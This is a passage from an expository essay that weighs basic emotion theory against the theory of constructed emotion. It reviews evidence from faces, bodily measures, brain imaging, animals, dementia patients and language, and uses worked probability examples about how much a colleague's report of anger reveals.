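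Gendron and colleagues tested this possibility with 54 Hadza, who chose the expected face more often than chance only when the alternative differed in valence. Participants who had been to school or spoke Swahili did better than the others. This could mean that people learn which face goes with which emotion through contact with other cultures, although schooling also gives people practice at answering unfamiliar questions from strangers.

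Ekman has defended his method, arguing that words cannot capture much of what a face conveys, that emotion words are hard to translate, and that researchers have no agreed way to score free answers. If one person calls a face "sad" and another says "disappointed", a researcher has to decide whether they agree. Free labelling can therefore make people look more divided than they are. But Ekman's points about language also apply to lists of words, and they don't explain why the Hadza had trouble when they only had to match a story to a face.

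### How often angry people scowl

Even if everyone in the world called a scowl angry, angry people might not scowl. To find out whether they do, researchers have to make people angry, or find people who already are, and watch their faces. The review by Barrett and colleagues covered more than 1,000 findings on facial movements and emotion, according to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, is the best-known proponent of the theory of constructed emotion, but her co-author Ralph Adolphs has argued that emotions evolved and occur across species.

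In *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (The Times, 2019), Barrett said that people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes. Another press summary, Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*, gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. By either figure, people usually don't scowl when they are angry. One team filmed families at home for four days and found that children scowled in about 16% of the situations the team classed as angry, such as squabbles with siblings. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, and Barrett and colleagues remark that a parent can ignore a facial expression more easily than a whine.

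Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) give the fullest summary of the numbers in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, which combines studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The complete predicted face appeared in an average of about 13% of episodes, or 23% counting partial versions. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face was .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

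Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, disagreed about the same results. They point out that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the combined effects reported across personality and social psychology. They have a good case that faces and feelings are connected. But a correlation of .30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is little help to a listener looking at one face. Durán and Fernández-Dols come closer to answering the listener's question.

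Whether people smile also depends on whether they are with others. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second smiled in a way that also wrinkles the eyes, which psychologists once took as a sign of genuine happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Across the two studies, whether a winner was facing an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

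"How happy he said he was" also points to a problem with nearly all of this research. To find out how often angry people scowl, researchers need to know who is angry, and the most common way to find out is to ask. If people describe their feelings inaccurately, the link between feelings and faces will look weaker than it is. Inaccurate reports could therefore explain some of the low numbers, so faces can't serve as an independent check on what people feel.

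People differ less in the expressions they think they make than in the ones they actually make. Researchers asked students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States to pose the expressions they thought they would make in various situations, and others did much the same with students in Canada and Gabon. The poses matched the predicted faces moderately to strongly for anger, fear and surprise, and less well for happiness, sadness and disgust. Yet few people in the other studies made the predicted fear face when they were afraid. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* reports that actors vary more, citing a study in which professionals portrayed the same emotion with many different faces.

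Studies of people blind from birth can only partly test whether expressions are learned, because blind people still hear others describe them. In the better studies, blind and sighted people made much the same facial movements during emotions, but both groups showed the predicted expressions only weakly or not at all. Blind people were worse at posing those expressions on request. These results suggest that people learn the poses partly by sight, but can make some spontaneous movements without having seen them.

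The most direct test of universality would be to film people in remote societies while they were having emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured facial movements this way. Both sides have therefore had to infer what the Fore, Himba and Trobrianders feel or show from how they judge photographs.

### Twenty-two pleasant emotions

Most of this research includes only one pleasant emotion, so it can't show whether pride looks different from relief. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone and describe to a camera a time when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, from gratitude to schadenfreude. Afterwards, participants chose the two to five seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most intensely, which gave the researchers 3,541 clips. The researchers used software to detect 25 facial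 movements in the clips, but kept only the 10 for which its results matched a trained human coder's well enough.

For each emotion, the researchers tested whether any movement was more common than in the clips as a whole. Smiling was more common for eight emotions, including amusement and triumph. Nine others went with different movements, such as a raised chin for determination and raised eyebrows for hope. No movement was more common for the last five, which included admiration and awe, although the software might have missed one, or people might express these emotions in other ways, such as tears.

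These patterns are real, but an observer could infer very little from them. People raised their chins in 75% of the pride clips, only 6% more often than in the whole set. If an observer thought all 22 emotions equally likely, seeing a raised chin would increase the probability of pride from about 4.5% to 4.8%. Even the clearest association, between raised cheeks and amusement, would increase the probability of amusement only from 4.5% to 5.8%. Manokara and colleagues describe their effects as small and expect that comparing pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones would produce larger effects. Everyone in the study spoke Dutch, so it can't show whether proud people elsewhere raise their chins.

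### Six million videos

The largest study in favour of shared expressions is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, which Cowen, Keltner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. They used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. They also classified what was happening in the videos, such as a wedding or a sports match, and worked out which expressions tended to appear in which contexts. About 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

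The video study avoids several weaknesses of the photograph experiments. The people in the videos were not choosing from a list, and most were presumably not posing for psychologists. But the network was trained on human annotators' labels, so it identified faces that those annotators would have called "awe" or "triumph". Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A smile at a wedding might come from joy, politeness or a photographer's instructions, and all three occur at weddings in many countries. People who upload videos have also usually watched other people's, so the study cannot separate expressions that humans inherit from those they learn from one another.

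It is still good evidence that people in many countries make similar faces on similar occasions. That may be more useful than a universal link between expressions and feelings for working out what an event means to the people involved, but it is evidence about the occasion as much as about the person.

### From a shared face to one person's feeling

The best-supported common ground is valence. The Himba, Hadza and Trobrianders could all tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, and people agree most often on what a smile means. People in countries that have a lot of contact with one another also largely agree on what the classic faces mean, and their own faces match those meanings more often than chance, but not very often. In a 2016 survey that Irish cites, 88% of emotion researchers agreed there was compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". That statement is so broad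 that hardly any of the findings about faces would force researchers on either side to change their minds. The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that Barrett and Ekman disagree much less than they think, and that each is right to reject the view they attribute to the other.

When people agree on which emotion a posed face shows, their agreement is a poor guide to what any one person feels, because the person in the photograph usually wasn't feeling the emotion. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, point out that researchers accept a photograph as showing anger if most people call it angry, with little evidence that angry people look like that or go on to behave aggressively. Similarly, almost everyone recognises a drawing of a heart, though it looks little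 like the organ. Observers can therefore all give the same third-party label, meaning the emotion they think someone else is feeling, and still be wrong.

Suppose the listener at the late meeting has not yet heard from his colleague and thinks she is as likely to be angry as not. Suppose also that she would have a 25% chance of scowling if she were angry, which is Barrett's figure, and a 5% chance if she were not. A scowl would then raise the probability that she is angry from 50% to about 83%. But people also scowl when they are concentrating, and few studies measure how often they scowl without being angry. If her chance of scowling when not angry were 15% instead of 5%, a scowl would raise the probability that she is angry to only about 63%.

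The absence of a scowl would be even weaker evidence. On the same two assumptions, it would lower the probability that she was angry from 0.5 to 0.44 or 0.47. If she later tells him she was angry, he has little reason to doubt her just because she didn't scowl.

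## Do emotion words match distinct states in the body and brain, or learned concepts?

Even if angry people rarely scowl, anger could still have a distinctive pattern inside the body, such as a particular combination of heart rate, breathing and brain activity. Many basic emotion theorists expect one. According to the theory of constructed emotion, there is no such pattern, and the colleague's body may do something different each time she is angry.

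### How a brain might construct anger

The theory, mainly Barrett's, starts from the idea that the brain's main job is to run the body efficiently. Waiting for a shortage or a threat before reacting would be wasteful, so the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it.

The account explains the late meeting roughly as follows. At five past ten, the colleague's brain predicts what will happen next from similar past situations, and speeds up her heart in case she has to go and look for the chair. It then uses signals from her body and senses to correct whatever it got wrong. She experiences the general state of her body as affect, which at this moment is unpleasant and activated. Her brain also interprets the moment as another case of something familiar. If the closest matches are occasions when people wasted her time and should have known better, it uses her emotion concept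 of anger, meaning her learned knowledge of what counts as anger. The result is an instance of anger, with its own heart rate, urge to act and feeling. If the closest matches had been mornings when a delay meant bad news, the same pounding heart might have been part of fear. If she had just run up the stairs, she would simply have felt out of breath.

Barrett and Lida explain in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that in an earlier version of the theory, the mind turned affect into emotion by categorising it. In the current version, predicting and categorising are the same process, and the brain computes valence and arousal as features during that process rather than in a separate step.

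Barrett and Lida compare emotions with abstract categories such as food. Apples and grasshoppers have little in common physically, but people in some places eat both to satisfy hunger, while elsewhere grasshoppers are pests. Likewise, an angry person may shout, cry or sit very still, and each takes a different amount of energy, so each should involve a different bodily state. Anger is still real, just as food is. Barrett writes in *Variation is the norm*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, that the lack of a bodily fingerprint does not make emotions an illusion.

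In their chapter of Meiselman's *Emotion Measurement* (2021), Barrett and Christiana Westlin reject the common description of the theory as reducing emotions to valence and arousal. They think a description of an emotion has to include both, but also needs more. Anger and fear, for example, are typically both unpleasant and high in arousal, so valence and arousal alone usually don't distinguish them.

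The theory's first main prediction is that instances of the same emotion will vary widely and overlap with instances of other emotions. Its second is that people who lack an emotion concept, or temporarily can't use it, will perceive and experience emotions differently. The first prediction is easy to satisfy, because bad measurements also vary widely. Results that fail to show a signature therefore count against basic emotion theory more than they support this theory.

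### Heart rate, breathing and sweat

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues looked for signatures of emotions in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Barrett was one of the two senior authors. The team combined about 200 laboratory studies, with 8,443 participants in total. Researchers in those studies had induced an emotion, for instance by showing a film or harassing people during a task, and measured how the body changed from a resting baseline.

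According to the fingerprint hypothesis, the bodily pattern of anger can vary somewhat and still distinguish anger from everything else, just as one finger leaves slightly different prints on brass and on paper but can be identified from either. According to the alternative, the population hypothesis, an emotion is like a biological species, a population of varied individuals with no single pattern that they all share.

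The table gives the average increase for three of the measures, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.41 | too few studies |
| Bursts of sweating | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Emotions clearly affect the body, but happiness and sadness are almost the same on all three measures. Breathing is noticeably faster in anger than in the other emotions, although that figure comes from only five groups of participants, whose results differed greatly. Someone with a heart monitor might do slightly better than chance at telling anger from disgust, but probably couldn't tell anger from fear.

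The results also varied a lot within each emotion. Chance differences between samples didn't account for about 65% of the variation in heart-rate results across studies of anger, and 83% across studies of fear. How the researchers induced the emotion explained little of this excess variation.

An emotion's fingerprint could be a combination of measures, so Siegel and colleagues trained a program to recognise the five emotions and a neutral state from all the measures together. It was right 31.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, but anger made up roughly 31% of the entries in the meta-analysis, so labelling every entry "anger" might have done about as well.

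This is strong evidence against a simple fingerprint, such as a heart rate that only fear produces, but weaker evidence against a complicated one. Most studies had recorded fewer than half of the measures, so Siegel and colleagues had to estimate more than half of the values they gave the program. Some basic emotion theorists also think that laboratory methods are too mild, and that the patterns would emerge if people were furious or terrified. Averages from different groups of people also can't show how much one person's anger varies from one occasion to another.

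Some evidence does support distinct bodily states. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports that certain bodily states appeared more often during some emotional video clips than during others. The participants were healthy older adults who all saw the five clips in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the differences.

### Brain regions and brain patterns

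The simplest idea about emotion in the brain is that each emotion has its own region. The most popular candidates were the amygdala for fear, the anterior insula for disgust, the orbitofrontal cortex for anger and the anterior cingulate cortex for sadness. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues tested these pairings by combining brain-imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007. They checked whether each region became active consistently when people felt or perceived the paired emotion, and whether it did so only for that emotion.

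Every brain region that became active for one emotion also became active for at least one other. The amygdala, for example, was about as likely to be active when people looked at frightened faces as when they looked at faces showing other emotions, and it was more likely to be active when people felt disgust than when they felt fear. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that it responds to things that are important and hard to predict, which frightening things often are. One person whose amygdala was damaged on both sides reported no fear when close to snakes and spiders, which supports the older view. But people preparing to give a speech, which many of them dread, show less amygdala activity than usual.

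This leaves open whether an emotion has a pattern spread over many regions. In 2015 Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar scanned people's brains while music and films put them in different emotional states. A program trained on the scans could predict which emotion a piece of music or film was meant to produce. The patterns it used also tracked what people said they felt. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* extends the approach to the results of many separate studies. The model identified which of five emotions a study had examined about 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It relied on activity across much of the brain, including systems for attention and memory.

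A program can classify emotions well even if no pattern is present in every instance, so these successes don't show that each emotion has a fingerprint. Imagine a brain with ten areas. During anger, each area has a 60% chance of being active, independently of the others, and during fear each has a 40% chance. Suppose a program classifies the emotion as anger if more than five areas are active and as fear if fewer are, and chooses at random if exactly five are. It will be right about 73% of the time. With a hundred areas and a cutoff of fifty, it would be right about 98% of the time.

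The program's typical pattern for anger has all ten areas active, but only 0.6% of angry episodes show that pattern. No area is active in every angry episode, and none is active only in anger. Two angry episodes match on 52% of the areas on average, while an angry and a frightened episode match on 48%. The program succeeds by adding up many small differences in how often each area is active. A high score could mean that real brains work this way, or that they have a stable pattern that each scan captures poorly.

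The choice of materials can also make classification easier. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers usually begin with categories such as anger and fear, then choose films or music that evoke typical and clearly distinct instances of each. A program trained on responses to standard horror films may get no examples of other kinds of fear, such as fear of a tax audit. One way around this is to have a program group the data without emotion labels. When Siegel and colleagues tried this with their bodily measurements, the overlap between the program's groups and the emotions was only 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match.

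Other researchers tested predictions of both theories in the same people. They asked 37 healthy people to lie in a scanner with their eyes closed and relive events that had made them angry, sad or happy. They searched the whole brain and found no area that was more active for one emotion than for another. Even with a lenient threshold, at most 7 of the 37 people shared an area of activity specific to anger. Brain activity looked more alike when one person relived anger and sadness than when two people relived anger. But it also looked more alike when two people relived happiness than when one relived happiness and the other anger or sadness, as basic emotion theory predicts.

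The researchers concluded that the results mostly favoured the constructionist side. They probably do, but less decisively than it seems. Scans of one person's brain always resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, whatever she is feeling. An experiment with 37 people could also miss real differences, particularly if a memory of anger is weaker than the anger was. A scanner averages over an enormous number of neurons, so it could easily miss a small cluster that matters.

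### Defence and attack in animals

The strongest evidence for innate circuits comes from animals, in which researchers can study such clusters directly. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked females, which they would not normally do, and even an inflated glove. Suppressing activity in the same area made the mice fight less. Lindquist and colleagues describe similar evidence about defence. Rats freeze when they hear a tone that has previously come with a shock, and the amygdala controls the changes in heart rate and blood pressure that accompany the freezing. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala can make rats retreat.

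A mouse has no word for anger and presumably no humanlike concept of it, so these circuits can't depend on either. Studying them also shows that activity in a particular place causes a particular behaviour, which brain scans cannot show.

The usual reply is that a circuit for a behaviour need not be a circuit for an emotion. Rats in danger may freeze, flee, avoid the place where the threat was, or kick their bedding towards it, and Lindquist and colleagues note that the last two don't require the amygdala. If all of this is fear, then fear has several circuits. Animals also attack to catch prey, to defend themselves and to protect their young, and people would call only some of this anger. Most angry people, like the colleague who complained to a friend, don't attack anyone.

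Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats did much to link the amygdala with fear, has argued that the circuits he studied detect and respond to threats, and that the conscious feeling of fear requires more than these circuits. Jaak Panksepp disagreed. Animals will work to turn off electrical stimulation of some of these circuits, and he took this as evidence that it feels bad to them. He may well have been right, but that would show only that the state is unpleasant, not that it is fear in particular. People, who can say what they feel, report a range of experiences when the amygdala is stimulated. In *Of Mice and Men* (2007), Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues answered Panksepp and Carroll Izard, defending Barrett's earlier conclusion that researchers should stop assuming that anger, sadness and fear are natural divisions.

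People probably have inherited brain circuits for defence and attack that are active in some of the episodes they call fear or anger. A listener may therefore learn more about someone's brain state from a report of fear on a cliff edge than from a report of anger about a meeting. There is no comparable animal evidence for pride.

### Three patients who sorted faces

The theory also predicts that losing emotion concepts changes what people perceive, and this second prediction is less likely than the first to come true by chance. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) tested it in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* with three patients who had semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose the meanings of words while their vision and reasoning at first remain largely normal.

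The researchers gave each patient a stack of photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide or looking neutral. The patients could make as many piles as they liked, as long as each pile made sense to them. Of 44 healthy people of about the same age, 42 made six or more piles. The three patients made three, four and four piles. One called his piles "happy", "nothing" and "rough". Another described her two unpleasant piles as "not up" and "really not up at all". The patients put between 36% and 47% of the faces into a pile consisting mainly of a different unpleasant expression, compared with 22% for the healthy group.

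Further tasks ruled out simpler explanations. All three patients could see the differences between the expressions, because they could match a scowl to a scowl and a pout to a pout when the researchers started each pile with an example. One of them did this perfectly. The other two still failed to sort by emotion when asked to make exactly six piles. Giving the patients headings such as "anger" and "disgust" did not help either, although this usually helps healthy people.

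Lindquist and colleagues conclude that people need emotion concepts to see anger or fear in a face, but not to see that a face is pleasant or unpleasant. Their results fit this conclusion well but come from three patients, and one patient's difference from the healthy group narrowly missed statistical significance. Smiles were also the only pleasant expression, so the study can't show whether the patients would have confused two pleasant emotions, such as pride and relief. *When affect overlaps with concept* (2020), a later study of the same disease, says that clear evidence against the innate view was still lacking, and asks whether judging valence might depend on concepts too.

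Children show a similar pattern. Lindquist and colleagues describe research in which two-year-olds tend to group all unpleasant faces as "sad", and separate anger, fear and disgust only as they learn what those words mean. Older children are better at many things, though, so learning the words may not be the cause. An experiment with healthy adults avoids this problem. When people repeat the word "anger" aloud thirty times, it temporarily loses its meaning, and they become slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces show the same emotion.

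These experiments all tested how people recognise emotions in others. They give some reason to think that someone without a concept of anger would misread an angry colleague. They did not test whether the patients could still become angry themselves, which matters more for self-reports.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

If emotion concepts are learned, people who speak different languages may learn different ones. In 2019 Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared the emotion vocabularies of 2,474 languages from 20 families by looking for words that cover two concepts. In Persian, for example, *ænduh* can mean grief or regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* can mean grief or anxiety. The more often the languages in a family use one word for two emotions, the more closely related those emotions presumably are for speakers of those languages.

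Jackson and colleagues used these cases to draw a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family, and the networks differed considerably. Anger was close to envy in one family from the Caucasus but closer to hate and pride in the Austronesian family, which includes Hawaiian and Malay. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, which suggests that people pick up ways of grouping emotions from their neighbours or from shared ancestors.

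All the families, however, distinguished emotions mainly by valence and by how activated the body is. Valence is also what the dementia patients could still see in faces.

However, using the same word for two emotions does not prove that people feel them as the same. English speakers say they love their children and love pizza, but they can tell the two feelings apart. The study is better evidence about which emotions people find similar enough to name together than about what they can feel. These naming differences can still mislead a listener who relies on a translation. He may hear "angry" and think of a violated norm, when the speaker's own word also covers envy.

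### Twenty-seven kinds of feeling

Researchers can also investigate how many emotions there are by asking people about a very large number of experiences. In 2017 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner showed 2,185 silent or nearly silent video clips, each a few seconds long, to 853 people in the United States. The clips showed subjects such as births, spiders, weddings and accidents. One group described their reactions in their own words, another chose from a list of 34 emotion terms, and a third rated each clip on scales such as pleasantness, arousal and certainty.

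Cowen and Keltner then looked for groups of clips that different people judged in the same distinctive way. If people always chose "fear" and "horror" together for a clip, the two terms would count as one kind of experience. The researchers found 27 kinds this way. They could also predict people's ratings on the scales from the emotion terms more accurately than the terms from the ratings, which suggests that valence and arousal leave out much of what people report.

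In a later reply to critics, *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) stress that there are gradual transitions between categories people have thought of as discrete, such as fear and disgust. Their 27 emotions are therefore not a list of separate basic emotions. Cowen (2021) likewise describes much of emotional response as blended. On this point he is further from the original basic emotion theory than his large number of emotions might suggest.

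The critics, Barrett, Khan and colleagues, suggested in *Nature of Emotion Categories* (2018) that future studies should examine more directly how much instances of one emotion vary and how similar they are to instances of others. The response format matters here, as it did in the experiments with faces, because people who tick "fear" for both a spider and a car crash can't report how different the two felt. Cowen and Keltner partly avoided this problem by letting one group use their own words, but those words came from the same language.

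When Cowen and Keltner made similar claims about the feelings that music evokes, other critics objected that people practise using emotion words all their lives, while hardly anyone practises rating arousal on a scale. People may therefore answer more consistently with emotion words because they have learned to use them consistently, not because feelings come in those categories. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the categories exist only in language. People could hardly have learned to use "awe" and "disgust" so consistently for new videos if nothing about their reactions differed.

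Pride and guilt were on the list of 34 terms, but neither was among the 27 kinds of experience. This is probably because the participants only watched videos of strangers for a few seconds, so they had done nothing to feel proud of or guilty about.

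## What does each theory imply about a person's report of an emotion?

The colleague in the late meeting had something at stake, unlike people watching short clips of strangers. She says she was angry, and the two theories differ on what "angry" refers to.

According to basic emotion theory, a person can be in a state of anger whatever she calls it, and her report is evidence that the state occurred. In Meiselman's *Emotion Measurement*, Barrett and Westlin write that researchers who hold such a view assume a person looks inward, finds a state and picks the word that fits it, more or less accurately. Since she may not be conscious of the state, these researchers check her words against activity in her face, heart or brain, and if these disagree with her report, they assume she is wrong. Barrett and Westlin reject this view, so its supporters might describe it more favorably.

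Even an accurate report may not specify which emotional state a person was in. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) reports that some studies have found bodily patterns for narrower kinds of anger, such as anger that makes people withdraw and anger in self-defence. If those are the real states, someone who accurately reports being "angry" could have been in any of several.

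According to the theory of constructed emotion, her report of anger is evidence that her brain made sense of the moment using her concept of anger. What else the listener can infer depends on what she has learned to count as anger. He can't be sure that it felt bad, because people sometimes find anger pleasant. The theory doesn't make her infallible either, since Barrett and Westlin accept that people can construct an instance of an emotion without being aware of it.

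### The exchange of 2025

Van Heijst and colleagues hoped to bring the theories closer together, and their article began an exchange in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. They sorted the research by four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what purpose it serves and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theories mainly address how emotions evolved, while the theory of constructed emotion mainly addresses how they work.

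Van Heijst and colleagues also think the theories explain different things. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, they define an emotion as a response that promotes survival and by which the body regulates itself after an external event. They define a feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes during that response. Basic emotion theories would then explain emotions, and the theory of constructed emotion would explain feelings. In the meeting, the colleague's pounding heart was part of the emotion, and she later described the feeling. If they are right, the listener doesn't need to settle most of the dispute between the theories, because a report is primarily evidence about a feeling and only indirectly about the body.

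Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected the proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They argue that splitting emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they rest on incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. On the theory as Barrett describes it elsewhere, the predictions that produce the colleague's feeling also adjust her heart rate, and she could be angry without noticing, so it can't be a theory of feelings alone.

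In *Beyond right and wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) replied that they did not want to decide who was right. They still think the theories complement each other, partly because both treat emotions as guides to actions that help an individual survive and do well. They suggest studying the parts of an emotion separately, across species. For example, in many primates, including humans, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to appease others in aggressive encounters. But people smile with all sorts of feelings, so someone could know what a smile was for without knowing how the person felt.

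Barrett and colleagues make the stronger case that the theories conflict, since the bodily responses of angry people either have something distinctive in common or they don't. But van Heijst and colleagues are right that researchers often use "emotion" for a bodily response in one paper and for a feeling in another. Someone who misses the difference might mistakenly think that a study of heart rates had discredited a colleague's report of what he felt.

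Many studies have failed to settle the dispute, and Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, think this is partly because the two sides hold different philosophical assumptions. They give the example of experiments in which people from different cultures tended to call scowling faces angry. A researcher who assumes that anger is much the same everywhere may conclude that the scowl is its universal expression, and may blame sloppy work for later results that contradict this. A researcher who assumes that anger varies with the situation will wonder what about the experiments made the answers so uniform.

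This explains some of the stalemate, though Barrett is a party to the dispute. The assumptions also haven't stopped either side from responding to evidence. Van Heijst and colleagues note that basic emotion researchers have given up looking for a single brain region for each emotion, presumably because the results were against it.

### Innate reactions and learned descriptions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a third account in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. He thinks humans share innate behaviours, such as vomiting, laughing and the smile that wrinkles the eyes, which depend on groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. People also learn emotion concepts, which they store in the cortex. Byrnes thinks Ekman is mostly writing about the behaviours and Barrett about the concepts.

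Byrnes compares this with anatomy. Everyone has a bump of muscle on the palm below the thumb. Speakers of one Amazonian language have a word for it, while most English speakers have never heard the term "thenar eminence". Their hands are the same. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because learning a word for part of the hand doesn't change the hand, whereas someone who has learned that bereaved people get sleepy may start to feel sleepy after a death.

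On this account, the colleague's report is evidence of both an innate reaction to the delay and the learned concept she used to describe it. Two people could have the same reaction, but one might call it "anger" and the other "stress". Her concept may also have contributed to the reaction, if she has come to expect late meetings to make her angry.

One reader objected in the comments that most people, including Ekman, use "emotion" to mean something they feel, so someone who discusses innate behaviours is discussing something else. The same reader objected that "fear" lumps together freezing, fighting and fleeing, although freezing involves a different bodily response from the other two. Byrnes largely agreed about fear. He answered the objection about feelings by saying that one could define an emotional state by which hormones and which cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem are active,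 whatever the person thinks about it. A baby or a dog could then be angry without having any concept of anger.

The reader thought this definition impractical for anyone without a brain scanner. Byrnes answered that people who call a dog angry are already making a claim about its brain, one that helps them predict what the dog will do. That is a fair reply when the goal is to predict behavior. It helps less with the colleague, because the listener wants to know why the late start bothered her, and a list of active brain cells wouldn't tell him.

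Another commenter reported feeling emotions without having a concept of them, and being able to talk about schadenfreude only after learning the word. This is more of a problem for Barrett's theory than for Byrnes's, although someone who has just learned a word for an emotion may reinterpret old memories to fit it.

### Why a constructed emotion can still be good evidence

If people construct anger out of learned concepts, their reports of it aren't necessarily less trustworthy than if anger were a fixed biological state. Lateness, for example, is also a human construction. A meeting can be late only because people have agreed on a starting time and on how many minutes count as late, but someone can still report accurately that it was fifteen minutes late. Barrett argues in *Emotions are real* that emotions are both "socially constructed and biologically evident".

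A constructed category may even be more informative about what someone wants than a natural one. Barrett and Lida point out that a dandelion can be food in a salad, a weed in a garden or a flower in a bouquet, depending on a person's goal. A neighbour who calls it a weed reveals something about how she wants her lawn to look, which the equally accurate botanical name would not. On Barrett's theory, "angry" works more like "weed", because people group occasions as anger largely by the goals involved, such as getting past an obstacle, and not by what their bodies were doing. If the colleague has learned to call herself angry only when somebody breaks a rule and should have known better, her report is quite precise evidence about her standards.

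By contrast, a state can be innate and easy to report but provide almost no evidence about values. A sudden bang makes nearly everybody jump. Suppose the listener thinks the probability that his colleague values quiet is 0.3, and she truthfully tells him that she jumped when a door slammed. If the chance of this report is 0.9 for people who value quiet and 0.85 for people who don't, the probability that she values quiet rises only to 0.31.

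Startle is an extreme case, and few would call it an emotion. Anger could be entirely innate and still be good evidence of what a person values, as long as its triggers depend on what that person cares about. The listener needs that dependence, which could be present or absent under any of the three theories.

Reports of constructed emotions may still be unreliable. Anyone can check lateness against a clock, but there is no similar way to check anger, and the colleague may apply her concept of it differently from one week to the next. The listener can also affect the answer by how he asks. Barrett and Westlin warn that the words researchers offer can change what people feel, and that someone who is excited but is asked only how happy she is will use the happiness scale to report her excitement. If the listener asks, "Were you angry?", his colleague may settle on that word for a vague irritation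 and then start to feel angry. Her report would be accurate by then, but poor evidence of how she felt at quarter past ten.

### When two people mean different things by "angry"

If emotions are constructed, a listener can learn less from the word alone. People differ in emotional granularity, which is how finely they distinguish between feelings when they report them. Some people use "angry" to mean that someone has wronged them, while others use it for almost any unpleasant, keyed-up feeling.

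Suppose that two people report being angry about the same late start, and that the listener again begins with a probability of 0.3 that each of them values punctuality. One uses the word narrowly. Her chance of making the report is 0.6 if she values punctuality and 0.1 if she doesn't, so her report raises the probability to 0.72. The other uses it for any bad morning. His chances are 0.8 and 0.5, and his report raises the probability only to about 0.41. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

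A basic emotion theorist could make the same correction, reasoning that the second speaker uses the word loosely. The theories disagree about whether he has made a mistake. On the basic emotion view, he may have mislabeled another state, such as fear, as anger. On Barrett's theory, there is no separate fact about which emotion he was having. He used a broad concept, and his experience may have been correspondingly vague.

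Either way, it helps to find out how someone uses the word. Barrett and Westlin advise researchers to measure people's emotion concepts whenever they measure emotional experience. The listener could ask his colleague whether she would also have been angry if snow had delayed everyone. If she says yes, her anger was probably more about being stuck in a room with nothing to do than about people keeping to agreed times.

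### Whether a heart monitor could overrule her

Suppose the colleague was wearing a heart monitor, and it shows no change between ten and quarter past. If all anger shared a bodily pattern that included a faster heartbeat, the reading would be a good reason to doubt her report. Some basic emotion theorists hold only that instances of anger resemble a typical case, so they would doubt it less. Byrnes could accept that she was right to say "angry" and conclude that her innate reaction was mild, or that it didn't involve her heart.

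Under the theory of constructed emotion, the monitor's reading is no reason to doubt her. Heart rate depends on what the body is preparing to do, and she may have been preparing to sit still and say nothing. If no bodily change is necessary for anger, the absence of one can't show that she wasn't angry, however good the monitor is.

Some evidence might still overrule her report. Barrett and Westlin say that bodily measures can't validate a person's experience "at least with the methods that we have currently available", and that doing so would require measuring the processes that create the emotion. They also expect that one person's anger may have a fairly reliable pattern in one kind of situation. If her heart had sped up in forty late meetings that made her angry, and in no late meetings that didn't, a steady heartbeat this time would be odd. But a listener who doubted her report for that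 reason would be relying on her forty earlier reports of anger.

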